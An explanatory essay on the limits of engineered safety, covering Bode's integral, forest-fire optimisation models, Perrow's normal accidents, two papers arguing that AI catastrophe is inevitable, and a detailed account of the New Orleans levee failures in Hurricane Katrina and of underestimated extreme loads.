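Another line of argument holds that engineers can only move fragility around, never remove it. Control theory has an exact result of this type. A feedback loop measures what a machine is doing and corrects it, as cruise control does with a car's speed. Let L describe how a signal changes on one trip around the loop, through the controller and the machine. The sensitivity, S = 1/(1 + L), then gives the factor by which the loop multiplies a disturbance at each frequency ω. The loop suppresses the disturbance where |S| is below 1 and amplifies it where |S| is above 1. Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, studied such loops in the 1940s, and his sensitivity integral in its modern form is

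∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π Σ Re(λₖ).

Here j is the square root of −1, and the λₖ are the unstable poles of L. Their real parts are the rates at which deviations would grow without correction. For a machine with no unstable poles, the right-hand side is zero, so suppressing disturbances at some frequencies requires amplifying them at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect.

The formula holds for a linear loop that does not change over time and has one measured output and one control input. The complete loop must be stable, and L must shrink at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies. If L shrinks only as fast as 1/ω, a negative term appears on the right side of the formula, and a loop can suppress disturbances at every frequency.

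Suppose a controller reduces disturbances tenfold at all frequencies up to 10 radians per second. This contributes −10 × ln 10, or about −23, to the integral. If all the compensating amplification must fit between 10 and 30 radians per second, disturbances there grow by a factor of about 3.2 on average. If it is spread evenly over a range 2,000 radians per second wide, they grow by only about 1.2%. The integral therefore forces a dangerous peak only in combination with a limit on the frequencies at which the controller can work. Real machines have such a limit because motors are slow and signals take time to arrive.

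A system can amplify a disturbance without failing. A disturbance that grows threefold may still be well within the safety margin, and there may be no disturbances at the frequency where amplification occurs. A stiffer frame or a windbreak can weaken disturbances without any feedback, and the integral doesn't require amplification at other frequencies in return. The integral also has nothing to do with whether a wall is high enough.

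### Forests designed for the expected fire

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle describe a looser trade-off that they think is common in engineering and biology. Their example is a model forest on a 32 by 32 grid, where each square either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands somewhere on the grid, and if it hits a tree, it burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterwards.

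With random planting, the yield rises until trees fill about 59% of the squares. Beyond that density, connected trees stretch across the whole grid and a single spark can burn most of them. A planner who knows where sparks usually land can get a much higher yield. Carlson and Doyle reached yields above 0.9 by adding trees one at a time, always where the expected yield was highest. The empty squares formed firebreaks, which were closer together where sparks were more common.

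Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, calculated the best spacing for firebreaks. A spark burns one patch, of area s, so the expected fire loss rises with s, but firebreaks take up a share of the land proportional to 1/√s, which is greater for smaller patches. The total loss is smallest when s is proportional to p^(−2/3), where p is the local density of sparks. Where sparks are one-eighth as common, patches should be four times as large.

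This makes the forest vulnerable in two ways. One missing piece of firebreak lets a fire through, and if sparks start landing evenly across the grid, many land in the large patches that the planner considered safe. In a randomly planted forest, by contrast, the distribution of fire sizes does not depend on where sparks tend to land.

Newman and colleagues show that a planner can reduce the largest losses while giving up little average yield. They gave large fires more than proportional weight instead of simply maximising the average yield. On a 128 by 128 grid, the yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with one degree of caution and to 0.888 with a stronger one, and the chance of losing the entire forest disappeared. They conjectured that the cautious designs would also cope better with faulty firebreaks and unexpected sparks, because their largest patches are smaller. They warned that caution could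 reduce the yield more in other models.

The model describes real forests poorly, and Carlson and Doyle say it was never meant to describe them. According to Newman and colleagues, when a planner in the model maximises yield, fires of at least a given size are about 32 times as common as fires at least ten times that size. In records of real forest fires, they are only about three times as common.

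Highly optimized tolerance is a good reason to distrust a system tuned closely to past conditions. It doesn't prove that every gain in robustness creates an equal weakness elsewhere. Carlson and Doyle say designers can protect against flaws and multiple sparks if they accept a lower yield. Bode's integral does enforce an exact balance, but only between frequencies in one type of feedback loop. Neither result shows that a particular dam, aircraft or computer program will fail.

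### Are accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a more direct case for inevitability after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear station in 1979. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999; first published 1984) identifies two properties that make a major accident more likely over time, whatever safety measures people take. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. The other is tight coupling, which means that trouble in one part quickly reaches others. When a system has both, small faults can combine and spread before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come from the structure of the system, not because they are frequent.

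He also argued that extra safeguards can make matters worse by adding complexity. Perrow's publisher notes that tests of a new safety system helped cause the Chernobyl meltdown. Another of his examples, given in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011), is the 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that society should not build systems of this type if an accident would have extremely serious consequences.

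Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers replied by studying what they called high-reliability organisations, such as US air traffic control and two aircraft carriers. These organisations had avoided disaster for long periods despite obvious dangers. The researchers credited their record to technical expertise, constant attention to small problems, backup equipment and staff, and a willingness to let front-line workers make decisions in a crisis.

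Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and her co-authors think both sides overlooked how engineers design the systems. Air traffic controllers have a good safety record partly because designers made the system loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors, limited the handovers between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. Perrow's theory would predict that an organisation running such a system could be safe, so this record doesn't refute him. Dulac and colleagues add that the organisations in these studies understood their technology almost completely, whereas the Space Shuttle flew with more than 3,000 waivers for problems that engineers had not fully resolved.

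Perrow's classification has its own problems. He rated whole industries, and Leveson and colleagues say the ratings do not match the accident records. Commercial aviation is complex and tightly coupled on his chart but has very few accidents, while mining ranks relatively low and has historically been very dangerous. Perrow admitted that he may have inferred some ratings from how often accidents happened, which would make the argument circular.

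One of their counterexamples, that no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident in more than 60 years, is weaker than it looks. If the chance of an accidental detonation were a constant 1% a year, the probability of going 60 years without one would be 55%. Even at 5% a year, it would be about 5%. As with dams, we can learn little about very rare disasters from a good record.

The critics' stronger objection is that Perrow treated redundancy, the use of backups, as the main way to make systems safer. He was right that redundancy has limits. When the space shuttle Challenger launched in 1986, for example, the failure of one O-ring seal led to the failure of its backup. But engineers can also remove a hazard, separate parts that affect each other, or simplify the design, and these changes often reduce complexity. They can also add protections that don't depend on predicting every failure, such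 as lifeboats on a ship.

Backups also don't prevent accidents in which no part fails. Leveson and colleagues describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs produced stray signals as they unfolded during the descent. Every component worked as specified, but the software treated these signals as a sign of landing and shut off the engines too early, causing the spacecraft to crash.

A modest version of Perrow's claim still holds. Complex, tightly coupled designs are harder to understand and control, and engineers keep choosing them because simpler ones are often less efficient. Whether an accident is inevitable depends on the particular design, so it can't be determined from the type of industry.

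### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) assume that failure is certain and imagine a rock climber who will definitely fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into death.

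The AI version of the argument has four premises. The first is that a safety failure, which could be defined as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, will certainly occur. The second is that the more powerful AI is expected to be at its first failure, the worse the expected outcome. The third is that safety measures raise AI's expected power at that first failure by postponing it while development continues. The fourth is that people should not do things that they expect to make matters worse. The conclusion is that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle that should make readers examine their assumptions. They do not extend it to precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, which don't make the instruments more dangerous. A levee that encourages people to build houses behind it would be a closer comparison.

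Cappelen and colleagues consider three groups of replies. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety measures can only become so reliable, since they depend on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires fine control, which destruction does not. If AI also helps with safety, its abilities to protect and to harm might stay roughly balanced, but even a brief shift toward harm could be disastrous.

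A system that is never perfectly safe can still have a good chance of never failing, if its yearly chance of failure falls fast enough. But if human fallibility keeps that chance above some fixed minimum, the system is certain to fail eventually if the danger never ends. The paper gives reasons to expect such a minimum but doesn't estimate it, and its size affects how soon failure is likely. If the chance stayed at 1 in 10,000 a year, failure would take about 7,000 years to become more likely than not.

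The length of the dangerous period can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose a failure in year n would cause 1.05ⁿ units of damage. With a 10% chance of failure each year, the expected damage from the first failure is 1.9 units. If a safety measure halves that chance, the first failure tends to come later and the expected damage rises to 21 units, as the argument predicts. But if the danger ends after 20 years, the same measure reduces the expected damage from 1.3 units to 1.0, because the system now has a fair chance of never failing.

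Another group of replies, which the paper calls holism, considers what happens after the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who will attack a village, a town and a city, when only the village can be saved. Saving it is obviously right, even though it makes the first successful attack larger. They accept the example but reply that AI may be different, because an early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a later one. That is plausible, but it makes their case depend on how people respond to disasters, which the climber analogy doesn't address. Other holists argue that people would learn more from a more serious failure, or that the benefits of AI could outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people would learn quickly enough, and they call the weighing of benefits highly speculative.

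The remaining reply is mitigation, or reducing the damage from a failure instead of preventing it. The paper objects that a measure can raise the expected damage if it makes the timing of failure less predictable. If damage grows with the square of time, a failure in year 10 causes 100 units of damage, while an even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 causes 125 on average. But the paper concedes that some measures both delay failure and reduce its damage. Handles fixed to a rock face, for example, would help a climber get higher and give her something to grab if she fell, so the higher climb could be less dangerous.

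Two readers who commented online on the abstract by Cappelen and colleagues raised objections. One asked whether the argument assumes its conclusion. The other said it overlooks the main measure that some safety advocates want, pausing or stopping development. Stopping the climber at four feet is also a safety measure, and it does not lead to a higher fall. The argument therefore applies only to measures that allow AI to become more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues seem to accept this limit, since they list a ban on certain AI research among the possible consequences.

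The paper appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. *AI Survival Stories*, a separate paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, examines four ways humanity might survive AI, so they do not treat humanity's destruction as certain. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) replies that they have not shown that extremely powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with people.

### A theorem about mistaken beliefs

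Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position: AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*, also call catastrophic failures inevitable in complex AI systems and support the claim with theorems. They model an AI system as an agent that moves between states, chooses actions and collects rewards. The agent plans with its own picture of the world, which may misjudge how likely or how bad some outcomes are. Jin and Lee measure the gap in real value between the best possible plan and the plan that looks best to the agent. A large gap counts as a catastrophic failure, or "black swan".

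With only two states or a single step, their model has no gap. With at least three states and two steps, they state that one can construct a mistaken picture that leads the agent to choose a catastrophically bad plan. This proves that such mistakes are possible, but it doesn't show that any particular system makes one.

A further result gives a minimum size for the gap when the agent is badly mistaken. Suppose the agent misjudges its chosen plan by at least 10 points and the truly best plan by at most 2, and believes its own plan is better by at most 3. The real loss is then at least 10 − (2 + 3), or 5 points. The calculation is sound, but the 10-point mistake is an assumption. Jin and Lee also say that the gap can shrink as the agent's picture approaches reality, so to show that failure is inevitable, they must also show that some dangerous mistakes will always remain. Their evidence for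 this is partly that AI researchers disagree about extreme risks, which suggests that some people are wrong but not that their systems must fail.

Jin and Lee's practical advice doesn't depend on the theorems. They want AI systems to be "antifragile", the writer Nassim Taleb's term for things that improve under stress. Developers would keep exposing systems to rare events in simulations or small trials, where failures are recoverable, and use the results to strengthen them. Like the argument about the climber, this gives some value to early, small failures, but Jin and Lee want developers to arrange those failures inside existing safeguards, while the climber's friends are supposed to withhold the chalk. If each round of testing removed a fixed share of the remaining risk, failure would no longer be inevitable. Their examples from current AI, such as repeated adversarial testing, show systems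 improving against particular attacks, and they acknowledge that these often fall short of full antifragility.

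## Why did the New Orleans levees fail in Hurricane Katrina?

Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans on the morning of 29 August 2005, and the levees and floodwalls around the city gave way in about 50 places. Water covered more than 80% of the city and stood over 10 feet deep in some neighbourhoods. A year later the confirmed death toll in Louisiana was 1,118, with another 135 people missing and presumed dead.

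On the eastern side of the city, a surge from the Gulf of Mexico poured over earthen levees and washed many of them away. This was roughly a case of load exceeding the design basis. But along the drainage canals that run into the city from the north, concrete floodwalls collapsed while the water was still well below the level their designers had allowed for.

The US Army Corps of Engineers had designed and built most of these defences, and it organised the largest investigation of why they failed, with more than 150 engineers and scientists. An outside panel of the American Society of Civil Engineers reviewed that investigation. The panel's report, *The New Orleans Hurricane Protection System* (Andersen, Battjes and colleagues, 2007), attributes about two thirds of the flooding to breaches, and the rest to rain and to water that ran over the top of the defences.

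They also report a Corps model of what would have happened if every levee and wall had held and the pumps had kept working. In the model, deaths fell by nearly two thirds, and damage to homes, businesses and public buildings fell from about $21 billion to $10 billion. Even the lower figure would have been the worst property loss in the city's history.

### Where the water came from

Much of New Orleans lies below sea level, in a set of bowls ringed by levees. Lake Pontchartrain is to the north, and Lake Borgne, which opens onto the Gulf, is to the east. Pumps lift rainwater out of the bowls into three drainage canals (17th Street, Orleans and London Avenue), which carry it to Lake Pontchartrain. In 2005 these canals had no gates at their mouths, so when the lake rose, water also rose in the canals, between floodwalls that ran through residential districts.

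Wind causes most of a storm surge by piling water up against the land. Low air pressure added about 3 feet in Katrina, and the storm arrived at high tide. The water reached 20 feet above mean sea level along the levees of south Plaquemines Parish, southeast of the city, but only about 12 feet at the mouths of the drainage canals.

| Breach | Approximate time | Water level | What gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
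| Industrial Canal, east bank, north | 5:00 am | below the top of the wall | the levee slid on weak marsh soil |
| 17th Street Canal | 6:30 am | 5 feet below the top | the levee slid on soft clay |
| London Avenue Canal, south | 7:00 am | 5 feet below the top | water pressure burst the ground behind the levee |
| London Avenue Canal, north | 8:00 am | below the top | the levee slid on loose sand |
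| Industrial Canal, east bank, south | later that morning | peaked 1.7 feet above the top | overflow dug away the soil that held up the wall |

The lake peaked at about 9:30 am, three hours after the 17th Street wall broke.

Overtopping and erosion caused most of the 50 or so breaches. At least seven of the major breaches involved levees with concrete floodwalls. Andersen and colleagues consider these breaches particularly devastating because of the dense, low-lying housing behind the floodwalls.

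### A storm "reasonably characteristic" of the region

Congress had told the Corps to design for the most severe combination of weather conditions "reasonably characteristic" of the region. The Corps turned this into a hypothetical storm, the Standard Project Hurricane. For the main New Orleans project, it used a 1959 Weather Bureau report that drew on hurricanes from 1900 to 1956. The Bureau also described a worse storm, the probable maximum hurricane, which combined the most severe conditions "reasonably possible".

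| Storm | Surface wind (mph) |
|---|---|
| The Corps' design for the main New Orleans project | 100 |
| Standard Project Hurricane, 1959 report | 101 to 111 |
| Probable maximum hurricane, 1979 report | 151 to 160 |
| Katrina at landfall in Louisiana | about 127 |
| Katrina at its peak over the Gulf | 161 |

Katrina's winds reached 161 mph far out over the Gulf, a day before landfall, but had dropped to about 127 mph by the time the eye came ashore. Comparing the design's 100 mph with 161 mph therefore makes the design look worse than it was. However, the wind speed at landfall understates the surge, which had built up while Katrina was stronger and had been a Category 5 storm, the highest category.

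The gap between 100 and 111 mph is less dramatic but harder to excuse, because the Corps chose a value just below the bottom of the range in its own source. The drag of wind on water grows roughly with the square of wind speed, so a 111 mph wind pushes about 23% harder than a 100 mph one.

That source also covered only 57 years, from 1900 to 1956. By the rule for broken records given earlier, the chance that the next 49 years, through 2005, would bring a worse storm than any in that period was 49/(57 + 49), or 46%. Hurricane Camille came ashore in 1969 with a central pressure of 909 millibars, compared with 931 for the most intense storm from 1900 to 1956 in the panel's list of major hurricanes near southeast Louisiana.

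The National Weather Service, successor to the Weather Bureau, revised both hypothetical storms in 1979 to account for more recent hurricanes. As far as Andersen and colleagues could tell, the Corps never adopted the new values, even for a project it designed later on the west bank of the Mississippi. It also did not check how the defences would behave in the probable maximum hurricane.

The panel concedes that it would take extensive modelling to say how much higher the levees would have been if the Corps had used the worse storm. It argues that the check would have let engineers see what lay beyond the design basis. They could then have protected levees against overflow, strengthened pump stations or pressed for better evacuation plans, without necessarily raising the levees.

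Corps officials replied that Congress had authorised protection up to a certain water level and would not let them consider anything higher. In effect, the design basis set both the minimum engineers had to build and the maximum they could plan for. The panel put Katrina's return period between 50 and 500 years, so such a storm was not an especially remote possibility.

### How the 17th Street wall failed

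An earthen levee has sloping sides, so raising it also makes it wider. To avoid demolishing the houses that stood right at the foot of the canal levees, the Corps built I-walls, which are thin concrete walls on top of steel sheets driven down through the levee. T-walls, which have a broad base on deep piles, are sturdier but much more expensive.

The 17th Street levee sat on a layer of peat, which local engineers call marsh, with very soft clay beneath it. On such ground, the levee and its wall can slide sideways in one piece. To check for this, engineers pick a possible sliding surface through the soil and divide the soil's resistance along it by the force driving the slide. The result is the factor of safety, and the levee moves if this factor falls below 1.

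The designers assumed that the critical clay had a strength of 0.19 tons per square foot. Borings near the breach put the average at about 0.13, which is 32% lower. Andersen and colleagues trace the error to the way the designers read their samples:

- They pooled borings from 8,000 feet of levee, although the ground around New Orleans varies a great deal over such distances.
- They set the design strength so high that twice as many of the measurements fell below it as above it.
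- They took the samples from under the centre line of the levee, where the weight of earth had squeezed the clay and made it stronger. The slide also passed through weaker clay beyond the levee's edge.

The designers aimed for a factor of safety of 1.3. The Corps' guidance now sets a minimum of 1.4 to 1.5 under long-term conditions, so the designers' target left little room for mistakes about the soil.

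As the canal rose, the water pushed the wall outwards, towards the houses. A gap opened between the wall and the soil on the canal side, and filled with water. The soil on that side no longer helped to resist the slide, and the water in the gap added to the force causing it by pressing on the buried part of the wall. The panel estimates that such a gap lowers the factor of safety by about 30%, enough to bring a wall designed for a factor of 1.3 to the point of failure.

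Multiplying the 32% and the 30% would not give the final factor of safety. The 32% describes only the clay, but the sliding surface also crosses other soils, and the 30% comes from a separate comparison of the wall with and without a gap. In the panel's analysis of the breach, the factor fell from 1.21 to 1.0 as the water rose. At about 6:30 am, a 450-foot section of the levee and wall slid away from the canal.

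### The 1985 test

The Corps had come close to discovering the problem in 1985, when its engineers built a full-scale I-wall and loaded it with water. The wall moved nearly 3 inches at ground level. The engineers wrote in their 1988 report that they had not loaded it to failure but that "failure may have been imminent". Unlike Boeing and Airbus, which kept bending their wings until they broke, the Corps stopped its test just as it was starting to produce useful information.

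The test mainly measured the strength of the wall itself, and engineers could not tell from a 3-inch movement alone how a levee would slide. Computer modelling by Corps researchers in the late 1990s is stronger evidence against the Corps. The researchers described the soil separating from the wall as the water rose, and water entering the crack and pressing on the wall. The Corps therefore had a written account of the mechanism several years before Katrina, but it did not go back to check the existing walls in New Orleans.

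### A factor of safety of 2 that fell to 1

The north breach on the London Avenue Canal shows that a higher safety factor would not have been enough if designers still left the gap out of their calculations. Later analyses gave that wall a factor of about 2.0 without a gap, well above the 1.4 to 1.5 in the Corps' guidance. With a gap, the factor was about 1.0 at the water level where the wall failed.

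At the south breach on the same canal, the marsh lies on sand, which lets water through easily. As the canal rose, water seeped through the sand under the levee and pushed up on the marsh behind it until the marsh lifted and cracked. Water then rushed up through the cracks and carried sand with it, leaving a hole that spread under the levee toward the canal until the wall collapsed.

Marsh is vulnerable to this because it weighs little more than water. A layer of thickness t lifts when the water pressure beneath it equals its weight, that is, when the pressure would raise water in a pipe to a height above the ground of

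t × (density of the layer / density of water − 1).

With illustrative densities of 1.9 times that of water for ordinary wet soil and 1.2 times for marsh, this height is 9 feet for 10 feet of soil but only 2 feet for 10 feet of marsh. The designers did assess uplift on the London Avenue Canal, but according to Andersen and colleagues they used a critical value suited to soil, not marsh. The panel could find no logical explanation for the lack of a proper assessment, since the Corps' own manual described the danger. The designers could have driven the steel sheets deeper or installed wells to relieve the pressure, but did neither. Here too, a water-filled gap made matters worse by bringing the canal's pressure closer to the marsh behind the levee.

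### Walls that were too low

The levees that water overtopped were often lower than their designers intended. Engineers had set the design heights relative to sea level, but builders measured from land-based reference points and wrongly assumed that these matched sea level or differed from it by a constant amount. Along the drainage canals, this error left structures 1 to 2 feet too low.

The ground was also sinking. The Mississippi used to spread fresh sediment over the area when it flooded, but levees now keep the river in its channel. The ground sinks about 0.2 inches a year on average, and more than an inch a year in some places. Over 35 years, that amounts to 7 inches at the average rate and nearly 3 feet at an inch a year. Everyone in the field knew about the sinking, but the designers made no allowance for it.

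By 2005 the floodwalls on the Industrial Canal stood more than 2 feet below their intended height, and the water peaked 1.7 feet above them. At their intended height, they would have stood slightly above the water, though waves would probably have splashed over. Across the system, surges generally exceeded the tops of the levees and walls by only 1 to 3 feet. Andersen and colleagues conclude that correct heights would have prevented some of the overtopping and breaches.

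Whether an overtopped levee survived depended largely on what it was made of. A grass-covered levee of well-compacted clay in New Orleans East suffered relatively minor damage when water poured over its crest. Some levees along the Mississippi River-Gulf Outlet, a shipping channel to the east, washed away completely. Builders had pumped them into place as a slurry, and many contained a lot of sand and silt. Armouring, a layer of erosion-resistant material, might have saved some of them, but the levees had none, partly because adding it would have implied that the Corps was planning for water above the authorised level.

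### Why the pumps could not help

New Orleans has one of the largest pumping systems in the world, with nearly 100 stations. Most were designed for about 9 inches of rain in a day, a 10-year storm. Katrina brought up to 13.6 inches of rain to parts of the city, more than the 100-year rainfall, and several feet of lake water.

Few pumping stations ran. Jefferson and St. Bernard parishes had evacuated nearly all of their operators because the buildings could not withstand a hurricane. The storm cut the electricity early, and the flood then submerged much of the equipment. The stations that kept running provided about 16% of the region's total pumping capacity, and they were not in the areas with the worst flooding.

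Even with full power, the pumps would not have saved the city, because they discharge into the same canals whose walls had broken, and the water would have run back through the breaches. In Jefferson Parish, canal water flowed backwards into the city through idle pumps. The pumps were not an independent backup for the levees, since a levee breach can disable the pumps too. British nuclear inspectors look for this kind of failure, which is called a common-cause failure.

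### A chain of levees

A levee line protects a city only if every section holds. Zimmaro, Kwak and colleagues (2018) call this a series system in a presentation on levee risk. If a line has n independent sections and each has a probability p of failing in a given storm, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for a flood over n years. With 50 sections at 1% each, this is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%. An inspector could correctly judge each section 99% reliable even though the whole line has only a 61% chance of holding. For the line's chance of failure to be 1%, each section's would have to be about 1 in 5,000.

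Where the money goes also matters. Suppose 49 sections each have a 0.1% chance of failing and one, perhaps with a gate that does not close, has a 10% chance. The whole line then has a 14% chance of a breach. Making the 49 good sections perfect would only reduce this to 10%, but bringing the bad one up to the standard of the others would reduce it to 5%.

The New Orleans levee system had many weak points. Hundreds of roads, railways and pipelines passed through the levees, and investigators found that many of the gates meant to close these openings were missing or did not work. One railway floodgate was out of service for repairs and stood open during the storm. At a pump station on the Orleans Canal, builders had left a gap beside the floodwall so that high water would flow around the old building instead of knocking it down. In other places, a concrete wall met a lower earthen levee, so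 water ran over the levee first and washed it out.

The calculation assumes that sections fail independently, which was untrue in New Orleans. The same hurricane hit them all, and the canal walls shared a design method that ignored the gap. For a given average reliability, shared causes make at least one breach less likely than the formula suggests, but they make multiple breaches far more likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all 50 sections share a design flaw that gives each a 10% chance of failing, and that none would fail without the flaw. Each section still has a 1% chance of failing overall. The chance of at least one breach drops from 39% to about 10%, but the chance of five or more in one storm rises from about 1 in 7,000 to nearly 6%. This matters because a city can often cope with a single breach but has much more trouble with five.

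### If the levees had been a dam

Andersen and colleagues compared the levees with guidelines that the US Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that owns many large dams, uses to judge dam safety. Under the guidelines, the tolerable yearly chance of failure depends on how many people might die. For a dam whose failure would endanger as many people as the New Orleans levees did, it would be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The levees had failed once in about 40 years, and that failure killed roughly 1,000 people.

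A single disaster is weak evidence for a yearly failure rate, and the panel chose this case because the disaster had happened. But if the levees had met the looser end of the dam standard, the chance of such a failure within 40 years would have been only 0.04%, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation.

The panel doubts that levees should meet exactly the same standard as dams. A dam may be a few thousand feet long, while a levee system can run for hundreds of miles. Dams also have spillways that let excess water out safely, and reservoirs usually rise slowly enough for people downstream to leave. These differences make the dam standard hard for levees to meet. Knowing the risk is still just as important, and if anything more important for a city that is hard to evacuate. Nobody had calculated the risk for New Orleans before Katrina, so residents could not know how far their protection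 fell short of what the government expected of its dams.

### Who was responsible?

The main investigations agree that water did not overtop the drainage canal walls before they broke, but they disagree about some of what happened in the soil. According to a National Academies committee that reviewed the work, the Corps-led team used field exploration, numerical analysis and small models in a centrifuge, which makes a model's soil behave as it would at full scale. The team concluded that a single driving mechanism was a key factor in each failure it studied. A team funded by the National Science Foundation and led from the University of California, Berkeley, proposed other factors. At the 17th Street Canal, it located the slide in a thin, very weak layer of organic clay.

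This disagreement affects where engineers look for other weaknesses. Those who think the gap explains everything will look for other walls that could lean, while those who suspect thin weak layers will worry about the ground between their borings, where such a layer is easy to miss. The National Academies committee advised the Corps-led team to keep alternative mechanisms in mind and to check for instability elsewhere along the levees, which seems right when nobody can settle the cause at the original site.

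The argument over blame has been more heated. After Hurricane Betsy flooded the city in 1965, the Corps proposed to stop the surge at the lakefront instead of raising defences along the canals. Andersen and colleagues report that the Orleans Levee District and the city's Sewerage and Water Board strongly opposed this, and that the Corps eventually dropped the plan. On this account, local officials were partly responsible for the surge entering the city.

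J. David Rogers and three colleagues challenged that account in the journal *Water Policy* in 2015. In *Study*, a report for the New Orleans *Times-Picayune*, Schleifstein (2015) summarised their conclusion as blaming the Corps, not the levee board, for the canal walls. According to *Major levee failure investigations after Hurricane Katrina*, a list compiled by the campaign group Levees.org, one investigation's report also says that the Corps itself chose high walls for the 17th Street Canal and that in the 1980s it mistakenly shortened the steel sheets under its new floodwalls, but the report's executive summary omits both points. Rogers and his colleagues linked the shorter sheets to a misreading of the 1985 test.

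None of these sources is entirely detached. The civil engineers' panel worked at the Corps' request, Levees.org campaigns on the issue, and Rogers had been a member of the Berkeley-led team. But who preferred walls to gates matters less than how the walls were designed. Gates at the lake would have kept the surge out of the canals, and sound walls would also have held water 5 feet below their tops. The Corps was responsible for the engineering, including the estimate of soil strength, the safety factor and the omission of the gap from the design.

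Andersen and colleagues say that no one person or decision was at fault. They point out that no single agency was in charge, that Congress funded the work irregularly and project by project, and that senior outside experts reviewed few if any of the designs. These problems don't by themselves shift responsibility for the canal walls to the levee board. An outside reviewer would have had a good chance of noticing that most of the soil samples were weaker than the design assumed.

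### The rebuilt system

After Katrina, the federal government paid for most of a new flood-protection system that cost roughly $14.5 billion. The Corps built a surge barrier nearly two miles long to keep water from Lake Borgne out of the Industrial Canal. It put gates and pumps at the mouths of the three drainage canals, so Lake Pontchartrain can no longer rise between their walls. It also raised and armoured levees and replaced many I-walls with T-walls. When Hurricane Ida hit Louisiana in 2021, the rebuilt levees around the city held.

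The Corps designed the new system for a surge with a 100-year return period, the level that the federal flood insurance programme uses. Armoured levees can survive some overflow, so a larger surge need not cause a breach, but the standard is still far lower than the one for dams. The National Academies' final report on the disaster warned against relying too heavily on the new system. According to Insurance Journal's *Levees Won't Save New Orleans in Extreme Events* (2009), the report's committee wanted people to see levees as a way to reduce the risk of flooding, not to eliminate it. Where residents could not move away, the committee suggested raising the first floor of buildings to at least the 100-year flood level.

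The ground is still sinking. In 2019 the Corps warned that without further work the system could fall below its 100-year standard as early as 2023. In a 2025 paper in *Science Advances*, Simone Fiaschi and colleagues analyzed satellite radar measurements from 2002 to 2020. They found that much of the city was fairly stable but that some sections of floodwall were sinking by more than an inch a year.

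A wall that sinks by an inch a year loses a foot in 12 years. The loss of protection depends on how quickly surge heights increase with return period. Losing that foot would turn a 100-year wall into a 55-year one on the imaginary coast described earlier, where yearly maxima vary by about half a metre and have no ceiling (ξ = 0).

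## Why are extreme conditions so often underestimated?

The US Army Corps of Engineers based its design storm for New Orleans on 57 years of hurricanes, and it did not follow up a test in which a floodwall had nearly failed. Such mistakes are common. Engineers underestimate extreme loads when their records are short, when conditions change after they make the estimate, when their analysis leaves out a type of condition, and when they treat safeguards as independent although one event can disable them all. Sometimes engineers calculate a worse case correctly, but their organisation does not act on it.

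### Short records

By the return-period formula given earlier, a 57-year record has only about a 25% chance of containing a 200-year event.

| Length of record | Chance that it contains a 200-year event | 1,000-year event | 10,000-year event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 years | 25% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 400 years | 87% | 33% | 4% |
| 2,000 years | over 99.9% | 86% | 18% |

Suppose 100 towns on separate rivers each have a 57-year record. About 75 of the records will contain no 200-year flood, and the engineers in those towns will tend to build too low. The other 25 will contain at least one, and the engineers there will tend to overestimate the danger, because one flood in 57 years looks like a 57-year flood. The errors roughly cancel across all the towns, but most of the towns will still tend to underestimate the danger.

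The designers of Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear station on Japan's Pacific coast, had a longer record than the Corps, but it was still too short. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the earthquake data for the site went back to 1611, or about 400 years, and included no great earthquake in the part of the Japan Trench opposite the station, where the Pacific floor slides under Japan. For the tsunami, the designers used 3.1 metres, the water level recorded at a port 50 km to the south after a 1960 earthquake in Chile. Further north in Japan, past tsunamis had reached about 38 metres.

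The gap opposite the station could have meant that this part of the trench did not produce great earthquakes, or that it produced them less than once every few centuries. Four hundred years of data aren't enough to tell which. Large tsunamis leave deposits inland, so researchers can extend the record by digging. They have used such deposits to study a tsunami that struck north-east Japan in 869.

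Designers can also use evidence from similar places. Chile had an earthquake of magnitude 9.5 in 1960 and Alaska had one of 9.2 in 1964, both in the same belt around the Pacific as the Japan Trench and both before Fukushima's first reactor received its permit in 1966. If ten trenches are alike, 400 years of records from each provide as much evidence as 4,000 years from one. Deciding whether they are alike takes the same kind of judgement as deciding whether a Pennsylvania rainstorm could have fallen on another valley. A simpler precaution was to increase the largest recorded magnitude and assume that the earthquake would strike at the closest point to the site. The IAEA describes this as common international practice at the time, but the designers of the first two reactors at Fukushima did not do it.

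### Conditions that change

Even a perfect record of the past can mislead if the future is different. Hydrologists use the term stationarity for the assumption that natural systems vary within fixed limits. Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) argued in *Stationarity is dead* that climate change had made this assumption unfit for planning water projects. The stakes were large because the world was spending more than half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure, much of which lasts for decades. Co-author Zbigniew Kundzewicz said that using the past as the key to the future had "lost much of its value for water management", according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *21st century water management*.

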